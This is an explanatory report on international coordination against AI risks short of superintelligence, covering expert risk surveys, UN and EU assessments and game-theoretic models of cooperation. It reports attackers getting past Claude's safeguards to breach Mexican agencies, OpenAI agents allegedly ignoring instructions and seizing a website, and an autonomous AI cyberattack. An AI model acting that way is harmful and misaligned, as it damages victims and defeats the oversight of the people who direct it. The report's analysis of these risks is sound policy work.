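# International coordination on AI risks short of superintelligence

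## What are the AI problems short of superintelligence, and what counts as coordination?

International coordination on AI risks short of superintelligence means governments working together to address serious harms from advanced AI that could occur without AI far exceeding human ability or taking power from people. These harms include help with making weapons, cyberattacks, sudden unemployment, political manipulation and unplanned wars. A country's own laws can address the harms that stay within its borders, but some harms cross borders from the start.

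In one case that crossed borders, attackers used two American AI products, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, to break into the computers of nine Mexican federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which draws on a technical report by the company Gambit Security, the attackers typed more than 1,000 requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude carried out about 75% of the remote hacking. It refused some requests, but the attackers got past its safeguards in 40 minutes. They took 15.5 million vehicle records and tax records on 195 million identities (more than Mexico's population, so the count must include companies, duplicates or dead people), and used OpenAI's model to analyze the stolen data.

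An Israeli company discovered that American AI models had been used to steal Mexican data. Nobody had identified the attackers when the news broke. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) described one unknown user, while Live Science later wrote of a small group. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Mexico could have secured its servers better, but it did not set the models' safeguards and could not close the accounts.

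### Neither superintelligence nor takeover

Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's now standard sense, is AI that greatly outperforms people in practically every intellectual field. AI takeover means that AI systems seize control from humans, against human wishes. Either could happen without the other, though people often conflate them. A superintelligence might do exactly what its owners tell it, which would be a different sort of danger, and a very large number of systems with roughly human ability might take over together. Challenges short of superintelligence are the serious harms that could occur without either superintelligence or AI takeover.

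The border is less clear for loss of control, a wider term for AI that people can no longer direct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

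Some events of 2026 look like loss of control only by the lower standard. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Agents also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission might open formal investigations as early as December. The word "takeover" in the headline is misleading, because agents that seize a website have not seized power over people. An accident of this size belongs with the problems short of superintelligence. So does what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which no AI seizes control,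 but people gradually lose it by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions.

AI problems short of takeover can still be enormous, because what sets them apart is how the harm comes about. An engineered virus or a nuclear war could kill millions of people without any AI system disobeying anyone. When the UN's scientific panel on AI released its first findings in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in a UN press release (2026) that science cannot at present rule out a catastrophe, whether AI brings it about by itself or people use AI to cause it. The statement gives no probability, but it treats malicious users as a possible source of catastrophe alongside AI systems acting on their own. The Mexican breach could also have gone much further. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, thought that the attackers had enough access to wipe the data and leave the systems beyond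 recovery.

By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can attack computer systems unaided. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* describes a tool that Russian-speaking hackers used to find and exploit weaknesses in French websites, with no human overseeing the attack. American companies build the strongest models, Chinese companies are some months behind, and most of the computing power is in those two countries. The European code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its rules for the most advanced models. Very few governments can therefore regulate these models where companies build them, though the models can harm citizens of nearly every country.

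The problems fall into five groups:

- Biological and chemical misuse: AI may give people without expert training some of the knowledge they need to make a pathogen or a poison.
- Cyberattacks: AI can find weaknesses in software and exploit them faster and more cheaply than human hackers can.
- Economic disruption: AI may replace workers faster than they find new jobs, and may gather income and market power in a few firms or countries.
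- Political manipulation and concentrated power: AI can turn out persuasion and surveillance in bulk, and may let a small group rule without the cooperation of many others.
- Military instability: AI may speed up crises, or make states doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike, so that each has more reason to act early.

Official lists differ from this one. The Commission's code names four dangers that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It mentions economic security and the concentration of power only as examples for companies to consider when they look for further risks. The report by Bengio and colleagues devotes a section to labour markets. Neither document has a heading for war between states, which is a little odd, because nuclear war was a leading example in an essay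 that changed how researchers classify the dangers of AI.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People used to sort AI risks by their immediate cause, as either misuse or accidents. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, as in Mexico. An accident is an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these categories leave out a third kind of danger, which they called structural. Even when a technology works as designed and its users mean no harm, it can change their situation so that dangerous choices become the sensible ones.

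Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning.

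The nuclear case works the same way. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI becomes good enough at analyzing sensor data to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The fighting that follows might not involve AI at all. It would be hard to blame anyone, since the engineers improved a data-processing system, the rival navy bought it to protect its own country, and the government that escalated acted on a reasonable fear.

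Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from others by asking whether changing any one person's behaviour would remove the danger. It mostly would in the case of a lone hacker, but a structural risk would stay about the same because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

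These kinds of problem can overlap, as when commercial pressure contributes to an accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, when Uber's chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

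Within a country, regulators can relieve that sort of pressure by setting rules that bind every competitor at once, but no authority stands above countries to do the same. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. If its adversaries reason the same way, each side will hold off only until the other gives it a reason to start, which could easily happen.

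The kind of risk determines what has to change (a person, a machine or a set of incentives), but not how many governments it takes to change it. Uber's problem was structural, but one country's regulators could have dealt with it. At least three countries were touched by the Mexican breach, even though it was plain misuse.

"Systemic risk" ordinarily means harm that spreads through a whole market, society or infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues use the term in a sense close to structural risk, for risks that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it in almost the opposite way, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market or on public health, safety, security, rights or society, and can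 spread at scale.

So two documents can classify the same event differently. Bengio and colleagues classify a novice making a pathogen with a chatbot's help as malicious use, while under the European code it is a systemic risk. They count job losses from the spread of ordinary AI tools as a systemic risk, but the European definition excludes such losses unless they result from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. A diplomat who proposes a treaty on "systemic risk" should specify which definition it uses.

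### What counts as coordination

Coordination is any deliberate alignment of policy between states. Several states doing similar things at the same time is not enough. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the two countries became the first to block Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes. On 12 January, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of the social network X over the same chatbot's images. Three days later it noted that X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Pressure from states acting separately can evidently influence a company with a name, an office and customers to lose. It is much less effective against an anonymous hacker, or against an open-weight model, which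 anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall.

The forms of coordination differ in how much freedom a government gives up and how far it has to trust the others. Sharing information requires the least of both. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the Mexican case, with a summary written by an AI system. The monitor binds governments only lightly. Any government can read it without taking on an obligation, and a notice warns readers not to treat its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members.

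Common standards go further, because governments agree on what companies should test for, how they should test for it and what they should report. Each government is still responsible for enforcing the standard at home, and some may not do so. The chairs who drafted the European code hoped it could become a starting point for global standards.

Mutual recognition of tests means that countries accept each other's results instead of repeating the work, as aviation authorities often do with new aircraft. This saves time and money, but a regulator that admits a product based on foreign tests must trust that the testers are competent and honest.

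Joint institutions are standing bodies with their own staff, budget and mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. How much they require of governments depends on the mandate. The UN's panel of 40 scientists is formally a joint institution, but it only publishes assessments, so it requires little more of governments than sharing information does.

The most demanding form of coordination is a binding limit with verification, in which states promise not to build or do something and let the other parties check that they comply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that collective rules require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. Information-sharing helps with the definition, and common standards draw some of the lines, but a binding limit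 needs all four at once. Even then, they add, success is not guaranteed. As precedents, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Whether an AI problem requires several countries to act is a separate question from whether cooperation would do more good than harm. The first depends on whether one country's choices harm others in ways it has no reason to consider, and on whether one careless country can undo the precautions of the rest. Even when a problem does require several countries, cooperating may not be worthwhile, because agreements can delay useful technology, expose secrets, and leave honest parties behind while others cheat. Advocates of strict international limits on AI often base their case on the risk of AI takeover, and almost any of these drawbacks looks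 small next to humans losing control of the future. Someone who thinks takeover very unlikely cannot rely on that argument, and has to weigh each measure's drawbacks against the more ordinary harms it would prevent.

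## How serious do experts judge these risks to be?

Weighing the ordinary harms of AI against the cost of preventing them requires some estimate of how likely the worst harms are. Past frequencies are little help because there has been no AI catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries for their judgment on 24 risks.

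### The Delphi study

The specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which they answered anonymously over several rounds and saw each other's ratings and reasons in between. They could then change their minds without deferring to anyone more senior. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

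The 24 risks came from an MIT catalogue that condensed 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and each expert had to decide what those efforts would be.

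A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe overall, along with misalignment, the risk closest to AI takeover.

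| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of itself, whoever or whatever directs them | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build or use weapons or to attack computers | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
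| Misalignment | AI pursuing goals that conflict with those of its designers or users | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | AI unintentionally producing or spreading falsehoods | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that the estimate for misalignment fell 8 points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of 17%. Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Three of them are in the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization), and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The estimate for environmental harm is the least reliable, because only 34 people claimed any expertise in it.

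The exact order means little, because a slightly different panel could easily have swapped dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%). When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% picked power centralization, the second most common.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability of catastrophe, and they warn against inferring one from the individual risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but these risks are far from independent. A pandemic that someone engineered with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the race between companies might have contributed to it.

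### What the percentages measure

The two best-known thresholds in the definition of catastrophe, 1 million deaths and 100 billion dollars in losses, differ greatly in severity. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars, so by their standard a million deaths would be about a hundred times as bad as the financial threshold. A loss of 100 billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, yet the scale that the experts used labelled losses of that amount or more "economic collapse". An expert who went by the words would therefore have given a lower probability than one who went by the number.

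A risk could reach the threshold through financial damage alone. One expert thought that even with mitigations, it would be hard to keep the damage from AI discrimination in areas such as hiring, insurance and lending below 20 billion dollars a year, or 100 billion over five years, though the same expert spoke of deaths in the hundreds. The researchers had already raised the financial threshold from 10 billion dollars because some risks on the list do more damage than that every year.

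The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks combines the chance of a million deaths with the chance of a very expensive series of cyberattacks, so it is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The published averages do not separate the two. For power centralization, the experts may hardly have been thinking of deaths.

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make accurate predictions, have produced much lower numbers. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournament estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as the deaths of about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and did not count financial losses. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of killing that many people.

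There are still good reasons to think the Delphi figures are too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it, and only a fifth of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Each expert also rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is wide enough to allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

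Even a 2% chance would be high for an event that could kill a million people, but it would matter much less for one that cost $100 billion, which the largest technology companies together now spend on equipment and buildings in a few months.

### Misalignment beside the other risks

Readers who think an AI takeover very unlikely can set misalignment aside, but they can't tell how much of the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities also depends on takeover. That category includes mass harm from malicious people, from misaligned AI and from plain failure, so it covers both an AI that helped a terrorist and one that copied itself across the internet against its makers' wishes. The survey did not ask how much each source contributed.

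By this panel's estimates, most of the serious AI risks of the next few years do not depend on an AI takeover. Weapons and cyberattacks are a clear example, because that category requires a person to use AI as a tool, and it scored almost the same as dangerous capabilities in both scenarios. Power centralization and unemployment do not require a disobedient AI either. Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, and four of them fall outside the misalignment and dangerous capabilities categories.

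The survey does not show that takeover is a minor worry. Under business as usual, experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information, even though they rated false information as more severe on average. The five-year horizon also gives more weight to harms already under way than to those that depend on future systems. The top category of the severity scale includes both a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity, so two risks with equal percentages could have vastly different worst cases. People who argue for strict limits on AI because of takeover mostly rely on that difference, which the survey could not measure.

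Misalignment was also among the subjects the experts disagreed on most. Some thought it unlikely but potentially catastrophic within a short time. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. The average of 17% may therefore reflect the views of very few of them.

### What two scientific assessments add

The panel's numbers are opinions, however well informed. Bengio and colleagues (in the *International AI Safety Report*) and the UN's scientific panel instead reviewed the research and judged how strong it is.

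More than 30 people wrote the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. They sent drafts to outside specialists, government-nominated advisers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but kept the final say over the text. They considered only evidence published before December 2025 and only risks that arise from the most advanced general-purpose AI. This scope excluded bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which their first report had covered, so the absence of environmental harm from the 2026 report is not evidence against the Delphi panel's 12%.

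They found the evidence on misuse very uneven. Criminals demonstrably use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but nobody has systematic data on how often. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, though AI manipulation was not yet widespread in the real world. Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remained unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds novices back.

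On systemic risks, which for Bengio and colleagues include unemployment, they found no effect of AI on overall employment but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. They also reported early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared five months later. The UN says the panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. They first met in March and wrote the report in about three months. It represents a broad consensus, so members don't have to agree with every sentence.

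The evidence on cyberattacks changed visibly in those few months. The United Nations panel cites a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software. The best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% within a year. The evidence on employment was still mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

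Both groups say that governments may choose the wrong measures if they act before the evidence is in, and may be too late if they wait. The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions in some areas, including the effect of AI on jobs and on productivity across whole economies, and the misuse of biology and chemistry by people outside governments. Studies show that AI lowers the expertise required for such misuse, but the panel considers the actual extent of the danger "poorly understood".

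The Delphi experts ranked the category that includes biological weapons almost at the top, while the UN panel finds the evidence on biological weapons among the weakest. These findings are compatible because a 21% estimate can express either a well-supported expectation or a great deal of uncertainty. The Delphi experts' comments suggest that their estimates for the rarer dangers often expressed uncertainty.

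These assessments barely cover the use of AI in war. The General Assembly limited the UN panel's mandate to non-military matters, so the panel could not examine autonomous weapons. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a mostly Chinese group wrote with contributors from several other countries, also leaves out military uses, though it calls them an important part of the subject. The Delphi study included autonomous weapons but grouped them with crimes that individuals commit using chatbots. Anyone who judged the danger of military AI by how often these assessments mention it would badly underestimate it.

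### The European list

The EU has to decide which risks matter because its list determines what companies must do. Companies that sign its code of practice must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, with some examples to guide them.

This list covers the Delphi panel's category of weapons and cyberattacks fairly well, and much of its category of dangerous capabilities. Power centralization is only one of the examples. Unemployment is not among the four, and the AI Act's narrow definition of systemic risk would exclude much of it, since a company may well replace its call-centre staff with a cheap, ordinary model. The Act has separate rules for risky applications, such as software that selects job applicants, but these concern fairness, not the number of jobs left.

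The omission is reasonable in a rulebook for AI developers. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but it cannot test whether a thousand employers will use the model to dismiss staff, and it could do little about it if they did. Governments can respond to unemployment in other ways, such as through taxes, benefits and retraining. But a government that adopted the four dangers as its only priorities would leave out three of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations in the Delphi study: power centralization, unemployment and environmental harm.

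### From severity to coordination

A risk can be severe even if one government can deal with it alone. With mitigations, the Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for unemployment and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. A government can support its unemployed without other countries' help, but it cannot close a criminal's account with a foreign AI company. Saeri and colleagues suggest that weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and competitive dynamics extend beyond any single country and may need international coordination. This seems right, but it is their own interpretation, as the experts were not asked which risks one country could handle alone.

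The experts gave the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. The governance category combines national governments, regulators and standards bodies, so a high score for it could support a domestic law as easily as a treaty.

Competitive dynamics had one of the largest falls of any risk, from 16.6% to 7% with mitigations. This suggests that the experts expected a large benefit if everyone took precautions. But the scenario assumes that organizations and governments make an effort, so the fall doesn't show how likely they are to do so, or that the race between companies and states is relatively easy to fix. In a race, each side's reason for not making an effort is that the others may not, and coordination would have to overcome this.

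The United Nations panel has firmer evidence on who would have to take part. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all these models. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated, with single companies holding at least 80% of the market at several stages: ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs them.

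An agreement on how companies build the most advanced models could therefore cover most of the activity even if very few countries joined, although it would achieve little without both the United States and China. The people at risk live in many more countries. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance, and that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. These governments depend on tests by foreign companies, which largely decide what to disclose.

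It also matters whether the countries that would have to agree see the same dangers. The Delphi panel cannot settle this, since 79% of the participants who gave a region came from Europe or North America and only 8% from Asia. The World Internet Conference report lists crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because they already cause harm. It describes the effects on employment and education as building up gradually, and catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but insufficiently understood. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel found, which suggests that Chinese and Western researchers could agree on a list of problems, although their governments might still disagree about what to give up to solve them.

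None of these assessments compares the costs and benefits of particular agreements. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost. The UN panel writes that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and between countries. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely include measurement of their real-world effects. The panel also cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are.

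## When does an AI problem need more than one country to solve it?

A government that knows which rules work may still be unable to apply them alone. It usually can if the people who cause a harm, the people who suffer it and the people able to prevent it all live under its laws, but many AI problems don't meet that condition.

Economists start from externalities, which are costs or benefits to others that the person making a decision has no reason to count. The economist Scott Barrett gave vaccination as an example in *The Next Move for Planet Earth*, an interview in Columbia Magazine. People deciding whether to get vaccinated mostly consider their own health. Those who decide against it may infect others, but they would get no reward for protecting them, so the result can be bad for everyone even if nobody means harm.

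If a government makes its AI companies test their models before release, its own economy bears the cost of the delay, while much of the protection goes to foreigners. Because of this cross-border externality, the government will tend to require less testing than the world as a whole would want. Another reason for international rules, given in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that AI development itself crosses borders. A company may train a model in one country on chips from another and sell it in a third, so each regulator controls only part of the process.

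### Five kinds of global public good

A public good is something people can enjoy without using it up, and nobody can stop them from enjoying it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast a stable climate, which meets both conditions, with ocean fish, which run out, and satellite networks, whose owners can exclude people. Protection against AI accidents and misuse is fairly close to a public good. A company that prevents a disaster also protects people who never bought anything from it, and it can't charge them for that protection.

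This gives everyone a reason to free-ride, which means letting others contribute instead. A national government can get around the problem by collecting taxes and ordering companies to pollute less. Barrett pointed out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that there is no world government to do this to states. An agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, which means each member must find it better to keep the agreement than to break it.

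In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods by what states have to do to supply them. Some require only the best effort of a single country. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, mentions satellite navigation and a missile system that could deflect an asteroid. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues suggest a breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program will behave as specified. Once one laboratory had found a way to do this for advanced AI, everyone could use it. A country might still wait in the hope that another would pay for the research. It might also keep its results secret, because work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable as well.

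Other goods depend on the total effort of many countries. Climate change is the usual example, and Anomaly notes that Monaco and Montenegro could stay out of a climate agreement without making a significant difference. Reports of AI accidents and attacks work similarly. Each country that collects and shares them adds to what regulators everywhere know. If one country doesn't, the other countries' reports are less complete as a whole but still useful.

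In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least protected country. Polio can spread again from any country where the virus survives. According to the task force, smallpox eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. The clearest AI case is probably the release of dangerous open-weight models. If nine countries make developers remove weapons knowledge from their models and the tenth does not, people in all ten can download the tenth country's model.

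Blomquist and colleagues infer that basic safety measures and monitoring should exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. For open-weight models, this is probably broader than necessary, because an advanced model can only come from a country where someone is able to train one. There are few such countries now, but there will be more if training gets cheaper.

Mutual restraint means states agree not to do something, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Such a promise may cost little money to keep, but each state has to believe the others are keeping it too, which is hard because software is easy to hide.

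Finally, states may need a common standard when using the same one matters more than which one they use. If every country used the same hidden marker for AI-generated images, a browser in Brazil could recognise one made in South Korea. A country that left the system would mainly inconvenience itself, so the standard would need little enforcement. The dispute is over whose standard to adopt. *Position* (2026) argues for technical standards like those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but warns that they can strengthen the largest companies and exclude poorer countries' firms that can't afford to comply.

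Anomaly thought Barrett stretched the idea of a public good too far by including human rights, since some people actively oppose them. The idea works best for outcomes that people recognise as good whatever their moral views. Almost no government wants strangers to be able to start a plague, but governments disagree sharply about what a chatbot may say about their leaders. Blomquist and colleagues include human autonomy among the goods that AI safety might protect, and Anomaly's objection seems to apply there too.

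### Ten identical countries

Suppose ten identical countries can each take a safety measure that costs it 3 and gives every country, including the one that acts, a benefit of 1. A country that acts alone gets back 1, for a net loss of 2, while the other nine gain 1 each. If all ten act, each gets back 10, for a net gain of 7.

All ten would like that result, but each does better by 2 if it stays out, whatever the others do. If the other nine act, for example, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all cooperated.

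A smaller group can still gain by acting together, since three countries break even and four gain 1 each. But when four act, the six outsiders gain 4 each without contributing anything, so every member would rather be an outsider. If the members impose trade restrictions that reduce each outsider's gain by more than 2, joining becomes the better choice.

The Montreal Protocol included trade sanctions of this kind, which applied once enough countries had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits only for the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without limiting their own emissions. Barrett thought this difference explained why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto failed. Anomaly called the explanation incomplete, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. The example supports Anomaly's point, since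 each country would act without a treaty if the cost of the measure fell from 3 to less than 1.

Penalties also have to be believable. Barrett's chapter describes how eurozone countries agreed to punish governments that borrowed too much, then failed to carry out the threat when members challenged it in late 2003. A government whose companies need AI chips might find it just as hard to cut off trade with a country that makes them.

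Now suppose that the measure gives the country taking it a benefit of 4, while the other countries still get 1 each. A country that acts alone then gains 1, so no country needs a treaty to act. Mexico's government presumably had enough reason to secure its own tax records whether or not its neighbours secured theirs. An agreement might persuade careless governments to hurry, but a government that waits for an agreement is making a mistake.

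Barrett thinks the differences between real countries make public goods easier to supply. One large country may gain so much from a measure that it will pay the whole cost, even if the others do nothing. Because AI development is so concentrated in the United States and China, this could well happen for some kinds of safety research. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful states acting separately may also provoke each other into racing.

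In the weakest-link problem, suppose that each country still gives up 3 to act, but gains 5 only if all ten act. If they all do, each ends up 2 ahead. If one doesn't, the other nine lose 3 each. A country has no reason to cheat when the others act, because it would get nothing instead of 2. Punishment therefore matters less than assurance, meaning good reasons for each state to believe that the others will act.

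Countries need a lot of confidence that the others will act. If a country must pay 3 and gains 5 only if all ten countries act, it should pay only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other nine will. If each of the nine is 90% likely to act, independently of the rest, the chance that they all will is only 39%, and a cautious government stays out. At 95% each, the chance rises to 63%, which is barely enough. Inspections and published test results can help more than fines.

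Some countries may be willing but too poor to take part. If the tenth country can't afford its share of 3, the other nine can pay it for the sake of their own safety. Each would contribute a third of a unit and still come out about 1.7 ahead.

### Which policies benefit most from joint action?

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) used four factors to decide which areas of AI policy most need international action. Two of them, cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules), concern what happens if countries set their rules separately. The other two are uneven governance capacity (some governments lack the staff, money or knowledge to supervise AI) and interoperability (different countries' rules and technical systems working together).

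These factors partly match Barrett's kinds of public good. Uneven capacity is most dangerous in weakest-link problems, and interoperability mostly calls for common standards. The ten-country example leaves out regulatory arbitrage because it assumes that the activity stays where it is, whereas real companies can move.

Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international action |
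|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Supervising companies that rent out the computing power used to train and run AI | Strong |
| Content provenance | Showing where an image, video or text came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities and other faults | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Setting out how developers should find and reduce dangers | Strong |
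| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who can obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

Most of these results fit the four factors. If one country's cloud companies turn a customer away, the customer can rent computing power from another country over the internet, so oversight in a single country is easy to evade. Biased hiring software mostly harms the country whose employers use it, and that country can ban the software at home.

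Chip distribution is a more surprising member of the lower group because a few companies in a few countries control the supply, but that concentration may also explain why it is there. A government that controls an essential part of the supply chain can restrict sales alone or with a few allies, and the countries that want the chips have no interest in helping it.

People disagree about which AI problems need more than one country to solve them. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists data privacy and cross-border data flows among the matters that might need international regulation. This is compatible with the result for privacy if each country can protect its residents' data by law but companies that move data between countries need to know whose law applies. The list also includes AI in warfare, which is not among the nine areas.

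*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the study, recommends leaving the lower group to national governments or to lighter forms of international governance. This seems sensible, but the study ranks policy tools rather than harms. Model evaluations can reveal that a model helps people make weapons or break into computers, and their high rank doesn't show which of those dangers needs a treaty. Unemployment and war do not appear in the table. To judge a harm, a government has to work out which tools would reduce it, and whether those tools would still work if other countries didn't use them.

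### Do AI companies move to escape rules?

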